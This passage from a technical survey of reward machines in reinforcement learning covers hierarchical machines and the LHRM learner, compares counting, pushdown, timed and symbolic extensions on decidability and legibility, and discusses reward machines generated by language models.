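where r is the discounted reward during those steps, and the machine earns 1 when it accepts. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent must choose its first subtask in BOOK. PAPER takes ten steps and leaves the agent where the rest of the task is worth 0.8, so its value is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.72. LEATHER takes six steps but leaves the agent in a worse position, where the rest is worth 0.7, so its value is about 0.66. The agent starts with PAPER although it takes longer.

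Like the hierarchical method for single reward machines, this algorithm can miss the globally best policy because it solves each subtask separately.

### The option stack

While the hierarchy keeps a stack of calls, the agent keeps a stack of the options it is carrying out. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. If the top of the option stack is not a formula option, choose further options until it is. At the start of BOOK, the agent might choose the call option for LEATHER and then the formula option for l.
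2. Take an action with the formula option's policy, and observe the new environment state and label.
3. Update the formula networks and work out the new configuration of the hierarchy.
4. Remove options that have ended. If an option achieved its goal, store the experience for the network that chose it.
5. Compare the option stack with the call stack, and add an option for any call that has started without the agent choosing it.

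The fifth step is necessary because the labels determine the hierarchy's transitions, regardless of what the agent has chosen. Suppose the agent has chosen LEATHER but steps on p on the way to l. The hierarchy then starts PAPER, and both of the agent's options end without achieving their goals. The algorithm puts the call option for PAPER on the stack, as if the agent had chosen PAPER at the time it chose LEATHER. If the agent completes PAPER, it can learn from this option too.

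Hierarchical abstract machines, which Parr and Russell proposed in 1997, also let finite automata call one another. These machines have no reward functions of their own and restrict what the agent may do next. Reward machines track what the agent has achieved without restricting its actions, so the agent must be able to abandon its current option.

The algorithm stores experiences for call options only when they succeed, because lower-level policies often fail early in training for reasons that will soon disappear. This makes learning more stable, but the higher-level values then reflect how long a subtask takes when it succeeds, not how often it fails. The agent could therefore prefer a subtask with a lasting risk of failure to a safe one that is slightly slower.

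### Handcrafted hierarchies against flat machines

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested the method in two domains. In Craft-world, they used open 7 × 7 grids and 13 × 13 grids divided into four rooms, each with and without lava. The 13 tasks had heights from 1 to 4. Their WaterWorld has 12 balls in six colours, and the agent has to touch colours in a given order. Some versions add two balls that it has to avoid. The results are averages over five runs, each with ten randomly generated grids or boxes.

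The first comparison used handcrafted machines, and the flat versions were as small as possible. Three methods learned policies for tasks in the four-room grid with lava:

| Task | Height | Hierarchy with options | Flat machine with options | Flat machine with counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILKBUCKET | 2 | fast | about equally fast | slower |
| BOOKQUILL | 3 | fastest | slower | slowest |
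| CAKE | 4 | fastest | slower | slowest |

The two methods with options used the same formula policies, so the difference between them came from the call options. A flat machine for CAKE rewards its higher-level policy only at the end of the task. In the hierarchy, the policy for each called machine receives a reward when that machine accepts, after far fewer choices. Counterfactual updates had the sparsest signal, because their only reward came from the final transition and they had no separate policies for single events.

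The hierarchy helped little where rewards were easy to find, as in the small grids and WaterWorld, or where there was no lava, since the agent then eventually completes the task whatever order it chooses. In one setting, the hierarchy delayed learning because each machine has its own memory of experiences, and its network starts training only when that memory contains enough of them. Machines that the agent seldom calls therefore start training late.

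### Learning the machines from easy tasks to hard ones

Handcrafting a hierarchy takes a lot of work, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also developed LHRM, which learns the machines and policies together. It adds machines to a library, starting with those for the simplest tasks. LHRM must be given the propositions and the height of each task in advance, but not which machines a task should call.

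#### Choosing what to practise

At first, the agent practises only tasks of height 1, such as PAPER. It moves up one level when its average return on every task so far, in every grid, exceeds 0.85 in Craft-world or 0.75 in WaterWorld. Among the available tasks, LHRM favours those on which the agent has low returns. It keeps a running average R of the agent's return for each pair of task and grid, and scores the pair 1 − R. The probability of choosing a task is proportional to its highest score in any grid. If the lowest average return is 0.5 for one task and 0.9 for another, their highest scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so LHRM chooses the first task five times as often. It then chooses a grid with probability proportional to the task's score in that grid.

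#### Inferring the root machine

For each new task, LHRM learns only the root machine and leaves the machines from lower levels unchanged. It first collects 25 successful traces for a task of height 1, or 150 for a higher one, and uses the ten shortest to infer an initial machine. To find successful traces for higher tasks, the agent repeatedly picks a random option from those it has already learned and follows it to the end. It may make PAPER and LEATHER repeatedly while searching for a BOOK trace, instead of wandering from cell to cell.

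LHRM passes the traces to ILASP, the rule-learning system that Ardon and colleagues also used. The learned machine must accept successful traces, reject failed ones, and neither accept nor reject incomplete ones. Like JIRP, LHRM looks for the smallest machine that fits the traces and searches again after a counterexample.

The search is easier for a hierarchy because the new machine is small. Counting a rejecting state, a flat machine for BOOK has nine states and 56 possible transitions between them, while the root machine in the hierarchy has six states and 20 possible transitions. For CAKE, the flattening algorithm produces a machine with 15 states. Adding a rejecting state brings this to 16 states and 210 possible transitions, compared with 12 for the root machine. ILASP must choose which transitions exist and the formula for each. In a hierarchy, it must also choose which machine each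 transition calls, so the search becomes harder as the library grows.

To speed up the search, LHRM excludes machines with cycles, in which two states can each lead to the other. The tasks in the experiments don't need cycles, but with this restriction LHRM couldn't learn a delivery task in which the root machine returns to its initial state after every delivery.

### What LHRM learned

LHRM learned machines for all tasks in all five runs of every setting. The table gives ILASP's average running time for the whole set of tasks, excluding policy learning. The last column shows the effect of letting each task call only the machines it needs.

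| Setting | Time for all machines | Time with only the necessary machines callable |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-world, open grid with lava | 1,623 s | 219 s |
| Craft-world, four rooms | 1,032 s | 195 s |
| WaterWorld | 35 s | 25 s |
| WaterWorld with balls to avoid | 67 s | 43 s |

A larger library thus makes each new task slower to learn. In Craft-world, restricting the choice of machines made the search five to seven times faster. In the four-room grid with lava, the time for the task MAP fell from 754 to 131 seconds. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest filtering the library before each search but leave the method to future work.

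Exploring with learned options made an even bigger difference. When the agent used only single actions in the four-room grid with lava, it needed 128 times as many episodes to collect its traces for MILKBUCKET, and LHRM learned a machine for that task in only two of five runs. It learned no machine for the other five tasks above height 1. In the open grid without lava, the agent found successful traces easily either way, but the options made them shorter. The average successful trace for BOOK had 21 labels with options and 33 without, and ILASP took 191 seconds instead of 529.

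Options don't help with tasks of height 1 because there are no earlier machines to use. In the four-room grid, LHRM took about 920 episodes to infer its first machine for the task BATTER. With lava in the rooms, it took about 46,800, because a random walk usually ended in the lava before the agent succeeded. The first machine for BOOK, a harder task, took only about 530 episodes in the same grid once its level had opened.

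Correcting a machine can interrupt training at higher levels. In WaterWorld, LHRM revised the machine for a task of height 2 after the agent had moved on to height 3. The revision reset the average return for the lower task to zero, so the agent stopped practising the higher task until it had mastered the lower one again. Its measured performance on the higher task temporarily fell to zero as a result.

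### Where flat learning failed

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then compared LHRM with methods that learn a single flat machine, using the settings without lava or balls to avoid. These methods were LHRM restricted to flat machines, JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM. DeepSynth and LRM look for machines that predict the next label well.

| Method for MILKBUCKET | Average time |
|---|---|
| LHRM, hierarchy | 1.5 s |
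| LHRM, flat | 3.2 s |
| JIRP | 17.1 s |
| DeepSynth | 325.6 s |
| LRM | 347.5 s |

LHRM and JIRP learned the same flat machine, with four states and three transitions. DeepSynth's machines, which predict the next label, had 13 states and 93 transitions on average. In Craft-world the agent can observe any event at any time, so the order of labels in a trace is largely accidental, and DeepSynth's machines mostly reproduce that order.

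LHRM learned the root machines for BOOK, BOOKQUILL and CAKE in at most a few minutes each. No flat method found a machine that usefully captured the structure of any of these tasks within the two-hour learning limit.

The times for the hierarchy include only the new root machine, since LHRM already has the others. For MILKBUCKET, adding the 0.9 seconds for the machine it calls removes most of the advantage over flat LHRM. For CAKE, the total is still small, at about 97 seconds in the open grid (75 for the root machine and about 22 for the five machines below it).

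LHRM also had information that the flat methods did not. It trained on the easier tasks separately, with a success signal for each, and was given the height of every task. The comparison therefore shows that a sequence of related tasks can make a complex machine learnable, but it does not show that LHRM could discover the same subtasks from traces of CAKE alone.

In WaterWorld, part of the difference came from how the methods represent guards. LHRM uses formulas, while JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM need a separate transition for each possible label. Six colours give 64 possible labels, 32 of which contain red. A machine for "red, then green" therefore needs two transitions if guards are formulas, but 64 if they are labels. The flat methods timed out on two tasks that combine colour sequences in either order, whereas LHRM learned the root machines in about 5 and 15 seconds.

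### Hierarchies for several agents

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) adapts the idea to teams, using levels of propositions instead of calls. The lowest-level propositions describe events in the environment. Each higher proposition stands for a subtask and has its own reward machine, which reads the relevant propositions from below and gives a reward of 1 when it reaches a terminal state. In PASS, a test domain with three levels, the second-level propositions represent different ways to complete the joint task.

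This arrangement could suit teams better than a call stack, which allows only one active subtask at a time. In BOOK, a second agent couldn't work on LEATHER while the first made PAPER, because l would have no effect on the hierarchy until PAPER was complete.

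## What each extension costs in computation and legibility

A hierarchy of reward machines can have far fewer states than its flat version but just as many configurations. We can check whether the other extensions share this property by writing the same small task in each. The agent collects n letters, where n varies between 1 and N from episode to episode. It then receives a stop signal and has to make n coffees, the last of which earns a reward of 1. Out-of-order events have no effect.

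### Letters and coffee in each formalism

An ordinary reward machine needs N + 1 states for the letters collected so far (0 to N) and N more for the coffees still to make. That is 2N + 1 non-terminal states, or 41 for N = 20. No two can merge, because each has a different shortest way to earn the reward.

A counting reward automaton needs two states for every N, and one counter:

- In u₀, {letter} adds 1 to the counter.
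- In u₀, {stop} subtracts 1 and leads to u₁ if the counter is above zero.
- In u₁, {coffee} subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero.
- In u₁, {coffee} leads to the terminal state t with a reward of 1 if the counter is zero.

Because the stop signal already subtracts 1, the counter is at zero when the agent makes its last coffee. The reward comes at that step, without an empty move. A pushdown reward machine can do the same with a single kind of symbol, x. It pushes an x for each letter, then pops one at the stop signal and one at each coffee except the last. In simplified Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), the task is

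Main = letter L(1)

L(n) = letter L(n + 1) or stop C(n)

C(n) = if n > 0 then coffee C(n − 1), else finished

Here is a run with two letters in all four versions:

| Event | Ordinary machine | Counter version | Stack version, top first | RML formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 1 letter | u₀, 1 | u₀, x Z | L(1) | 0 |
| letter | 2 letters | u₀, 2 | u₀, x x Z | L(2) | 0 |
| stop | 2 coffees to make | u₁, 1 | u₁, x Z | C(2) | 0 |
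| coffee | 1 coffee to make | u₁, 0 | u₁, Z | C(1) | 0 |
| coffee | t | t | t | finished | 1 |

The stack has no advantage over the counter here because all its symbols are alike. A task monitor could also count by incrementing and decrementing a register, but a designer would have to write the monitor by hand because the SPECTRL language has no construct for counting.

A hierarchy could handle every N with only three non-accepting states if a machine could call itself. Machine K would read a letter, then either read the stop signal or call K again, and finally read a coffee. Each call would add one letter before the stop signal and one coffee after it. But Furelos-Blanco and colleagues don't allow a machine to call itself, so the designer would have to write 20 copies of K, each calling the next. Together, the copies would have 60 non-accepting states, which is more than the ordinary machine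 has.

Random rewards and transitions don't reduce the number of states needed for this task. Suppose a probabilistic reward machine always gave the correct reward. We could keep one possible next state for each machine state and label, and delete the others. The rewards would still be correct, because every remaining run was already possible. The result would be an ordinary reward machine with no more states than the original. An ordinary reward machine needs at least 41 states for this task, so the original must have at least 41 too.

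Clocks measure how long the agent took and don't count the letters it collected. Alur and Dill (1994) proved in *A Theory of Timed Automata* that the label sequences a timed automaton accepts form a regular language once the times are removed. A timed reward machine therefore can't handle every n either.

The other extensions need the counting done outside the machine. If the environment state includes the number of letters and the number of coffees, a symbolic reward machine can use the guard "coffees = letters" and needs only two states. Without those numbers, it needs 41 states. A numeric reward machine could count down the coffees still to make, but its symbols don't indicate increases, so it can't determine how many letters came first. First-order guards could treat letters from different senders alike, but no quantifier compares the number of letters with the number of coffees.

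### The same configurations in a shorter description

For N = 20, the counter, stack and RML versions each have 41 non-terminal configurations, as many as the ordinary machine has states. In the counter version, u₀ occurs with counts from 0 to 20 and u₁ with counts from 0 to 19. In the office grid with 108 cells and four actions, tabular Q-learning has to learn 41 × 108 × 4 = 17,712 values in every version. With a full set of counterfactual updates, the learner makes 41 updates per step.

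A top-1 policy sees only the machine state and the top stack symbol. This reduces the number of cases it must distinguish from 41 to four, which leaves 1,728 values. That information is enough here because the agent always heads for either the next letter or the coffee machine.

A short description could save far more work when the agent has to infer the machine. Three propositions give eight possible labels, so a solver has to fill in 41 × 8 = 328 transitions for the ordinary machine but only 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 for the counter version, one for each combination of machine state, label and zero-test result. However, none of the works on counters discussed so far includes a learner that infers the machine.

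The table compares the extensions in general. k is the number of counters, and m is the highest value each can take. In the last column, "none" refers only to the works that introduced each machine.

| Machine | What it adds | Configurations | Counterfactual updates per step | What the designer supplies | Method to learn it from traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | \|U\| | \|U\| | labelling function | yes |
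| Stochastic | random rewards | \|U\| | \|U\|, with sampled rewards | labelling function; noise bound if the machine is unknown | yes |
| Probabilistic | random transitions | \|U\|, sometimes hidden from the agent | \|U\|, each averaging over next states | labelling function; probabilities, unless learned | yes |
| Counting | counters | \|U\| (m + 1)^k | one per configuration, or per observed one | labelling function; increments and zero tests | none |
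| Pushdown | a stack | \|U\| × possible stacks | \|U\| × observed stacks | labelling function; rules for pushing and popping | none |
| Numeric | variables with finite ranges | states of the unfolded machine | one per state, or one per current subtask if coupled | labelling function; variables and their bounds | none |
| Task monitor | real-valued registers | infinitely many | not used | formula; measures such as distance | none |
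| RML | values stored from events | reachable formulas, possibly infinitely many | not used | specification; event types | none |
| Timed | clocks | \|U\| × clock readings or regions | up to \|U\| × readings × delays | labelling function; clock guards | none |
| Symbolic | formulas over the raw state | \|U\| | \|U\|, each testing guards | guards or a template | yes |
| First-order | quantifiers and a buffer | \|U\| × buffer contents | not used | detectors that identify objects | yes |
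| Hierarchy | calls between machines | as many as the flat machine has states | shared updates for each formula | labelling function; height of each task | yes |

Every extension that comes with an algorithm for learning the machine has finite memory, not counting the environment state. Extensions that use counters, stacks, registers or clocks have no such algorithm, so a person has to specify those machines correctly.

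### Questions that an algorithm can always answer

Before training starts, a designer might want a program to check whether a machine can ever give a certain reward, or whether two machines reward the same behaviour, for example after someone has simplified a diagram. For a given machine and reward value, the label sequences whose last step earns that reward form a language. The first check is whether this language is empty, and the second is whether two machines have the same language for every reward value. Automata theorists settled both questions for the main types of memory long before reward machines existed.

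For *finite automata*, it is easy to check whether a state can be reached and whether two machines always give the same rewards. A program checks reachability by following the arrows from the initial state. To compare two machines, it runs both on the same labels and looks for a reachable pair of states with different rewards. Two 41-state machines have only 1,681 pairs of states. Moore proved in 1956 that if two machines differ, some label sequence shorter than their combined number of states distinguishes them. Rabin and Scott (1959) gave the corresponding results for automata that accept or reject, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*.

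*Symbolic automata* allow the same procedures if the logic is decidable. Van Noord and Gerdemann extended finite automata to allow predicates on transitions in 2001. The program uses a solver to check whether any environment state satisfies both guards, instead of comparing labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* uses linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. If guards can also refer to the whole history, as in Zhou and Li's machines, the procedures are no longer guaranteed to give an answer.

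For *timed automata*, Alur and Dill proved that the first question is decidable by reducing the infinitely many clock readings to a finite number of regions. This number can grow exponentially with the number of clocks. Alur and Dill's general bound is 960 regions for the small taxi machine of Majumdar and colleagues, which has two clocks with largest constants of 1 and 14. The second question is decidable if the machine never has a choice between two transitions, and undecidable otherwise.

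*Deterministic pushdown automata* have a fast test for the first question. The second, whether two machines are equivalent, remained open for about thirty years until Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is decidable. The known algorithms can take enormously long in the worst case. A related question, whether one machine rewards everything that another does, is undecidable. So a program can always determine whether a revised pushdown machine is equivalent to the old one, but not always whether the revision only added rewarded behaviour.

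With *two counters*, no general procedure can answer either question. Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters can simulate a Turing machine, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. Removing empty moves doesn't make the questions decidable, because the automaton can carry out one step of the simulation at each environment step. A single counter is a special case of a stack, so both questions are still decidable for the letters-and-coffee machine.

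Even very small machines can be hard to analyse. Suppose the agent collects n letters and receives the stop signal. The machine then repeatedly updates the number, halving it if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, and gives a reward if the number ever reaches 1. A machine with five non-terminal states and two counters can do this, with one change to the counters at each step. The Collatz conjecture, unsolved since the 1930s, says that every n eventually earns the reward.

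*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* leaves open which questions are decidable for RML. But a specification with two stored numbers that it can increment, decrement and compare with zero could apparently simulate a two-counter machine, so some questions would be undecidable for RML as a whole.

In practice, a limit on episode length makes all these questions decidable for machines with counters or stacks, because a program can first flatten the machine into a table of configurations. The amount of computation then depends on the number of configurations, and a computer can easily check tens of thousands.

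The second question also depends on the environment. As Xu and colleagues point out, two machines encode the same rewards in an environment if they differ only on label sequences it never produces. If the office never has more than 20 letters, the 41-state machine and the counter version are equivalent, although only the counter version is correct for 21 letters. Methods that infer a machine from behaviour can at best recover one that is equivalent in this weaker sense. For example, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses a SAT solver to find a machine equivalent to the true one from an agent's optimal policy, without observing rewards or machine states.

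### Whether a shorter machine is easier to read

Legibility is part of the case for extensions. Bester and colleagues argue that their automata gain expressive power without becoming more complex, and that the large reward machines they replace are hard to specify and verify. Donnelly and colleagues argue that RML is more readable because it defines events separately from the task, so the main specification contains only the events' names.

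The letters-and-coffee task partly supports them. A reader can check the counter version with one short argument: in u₀, the counter equals the number of letters collected, and in u₁ it is one less than the number of coffees still to make. The 41-state diagram follows a simple pattern, but a reader has to check every arrow to be sure the pattern holds, and few people would notice an error such as an arrow from "17 letters" to "16 coffees to make".

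But it is also easier to make a mistake in the counter version that affects every n. If the stop signal left the counter unchanged instead of subtracting 1, the agent would have to make n + 1 coffees for every n, and only one number on one arrow of the diagram would differ. To make the same mistake in the ordinary machine, the designer would have to draw 20 wrong arrows.

Published examples contain slips of this kind. In Donnelly and colleagues' conditional task, the agent must go to C if it has observed A fewer than 3 times, and to D otherwise. The printed specification reverses the two branches. After a single A, the stored number is 1, so the test "n > 2.5" fails and the specification sends the agent to D. The code they ran may be correct. Bester and colleagues label an arrow in their running example with a reward of 0, but their text gives the reward as 1.

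Other examples are correct as diagrams but reward something the designer probably didn't intend. The counting automaton for A, B and C accepts a C that comes too early, the maze machine of Varricchione and colleagues can end before its stack is empty, and the timed taxi can meet the requirement for "slow" driving with a tiny delay. In each case the problem is in a guard or the memory, not in the arrangement of states. Calls can also mislead a reader. In BOOK, an event that seems to start LEATHER has no effect while PAPER is active.

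These cases show that the number of states is a poor measure of how much a reader has to check. A better measure would also count every guard, counter update and reward. The cases don't prove that large diagrams are safer, since a mistake in a machine with thousands of states might never be found, while most readers can find one in a two-state machine by tracing a few events.

A short machine can also lack the division into subtasks that makes a reward machine useful to read. Levina and colleagues acknowledge that numeric reward machines, such as the two-state one for Delivery, provide neither task decomposition nor intermediate guidance, which they consider an essential property of reward machines.

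User studies would be the obvious way to settle the matter. A brief search found none for reward machines, although some may exist. Research on explaining other kinds of reward function suggests how such a study could work. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants saw explanations of an agent's rewards in a strategy game and then predicted its actions. The paper's review of earlier work found no comprehensive method for assessing how well people understand a reward function. For reward machines, researchers could plant a mistake in both the 41-state diagram and the counter version, show each to a different group, and compare how often each group finds it.

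### Machines written by language models

Designers can also, increasingly, let a language model write the machine and then check the result. Legibility matters more in this case because the person checking the machine did not think through its states when it was written.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plain-language description of the task and an image of the environment. One model generates an ordinary reward machine, the labelling functions as Python code, and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises this draft, and the first revises it over several rounds. A person can replace the second model in any round. The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so the agent can reuse what it learned about "pick up a blue key" in another task with a similar step.

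Agents trained with these machines solved long tasks with keys and doors in which all the baselines failed. Creus Castanver and colleagues also report what people had to correct, which gives some evidence of how such machines go wrong:

| Environment | What a person changed |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | nothing; a check after three rounds found the machine correct |
| UnlockPickup | added a missing transition for an agent that drops the key |
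| BlockedUnlockPickup | nothing |
| KeyCorridor | asked for intermediate rewards, for example for entering new rooms |
| Craftium, a Minecraft-like world | nothing |
| Meta-World, robot arm tasks | rescaled rewards, because the robot grasped objects without moving them |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | nothing; another language model judged the results |

Only the first of these corrections concerned the structure of the automaton, which was missing an arrow. A reader could check every arrow in the diagram and still not notice that one was missing. In Meta-World, the events were right but the numbers were wrong. The problem is described in terms of what the robot did, which suggests that someone noticed it during training rather than by reading the machine.

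Creus Castanver and colleagues say that the generated machines are interpretable and easy to modify, but they did not measure how well people understood them. A model judged the machines for the 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and nobody checked them by hand. The judge found that larger models wrote correct machines more often, and it rated Mistral-Small as better at writing the automaton than the labelling code. Errors in the labelling code are not visible in the diagram, which shows only the names of the events. If the code for "has key" is wrong, a legible machine still rewards the wrong behaviour.

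*RM-VLM* (2026) does even more of the work outside the diagram. A language model chooses one set of propositions for all tasks, splits each task into independent subtasks, and combines their machines into one. An image-processing model then decides at which steps of each recorded episode a proposition was true. Its answers can be wrong, so the method treats the model as a noisy labelling function. A person can read the resulting machine, but the detectors have no formula or code that would show what counts as an event.

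A program could do some of the checking. Creus Castanver and colleagues give a condition under which the machine's additional rewards should not change the optimal policy. No cycle in the diagram may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can collect before it. For an ordinary reward machine, an algorithm can easily test whether any cycle has a positive total. In UnlockPickup, for instance, picking up the key earns 0.1 and losing it earns -0.1, so the cycle adds up to zero.

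The condition is not quite sufficient, though. Suppose an agent can reach the goal in five moves, or in six through a door that earns a bonus of 0.1 on the third move. The final reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. There are no cycles, and the final reward is ten times the bonus. Without the bonus, the shorter route is better, with a discounted return of 0.961 against 0.951. With the bonus, the longer route's return rises to about 1.05 and it becomes optimal.

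Creus Castanver and colleagues leave formal verification to future work. Their machines are finite, so a program could answer both questions from the previous section about any of them, including whether the agent can still earn the final reward after it drops the key. If a language model wrote an automaton with two counters, no program could be guaranteed to answer such questions without a limit on episode length.
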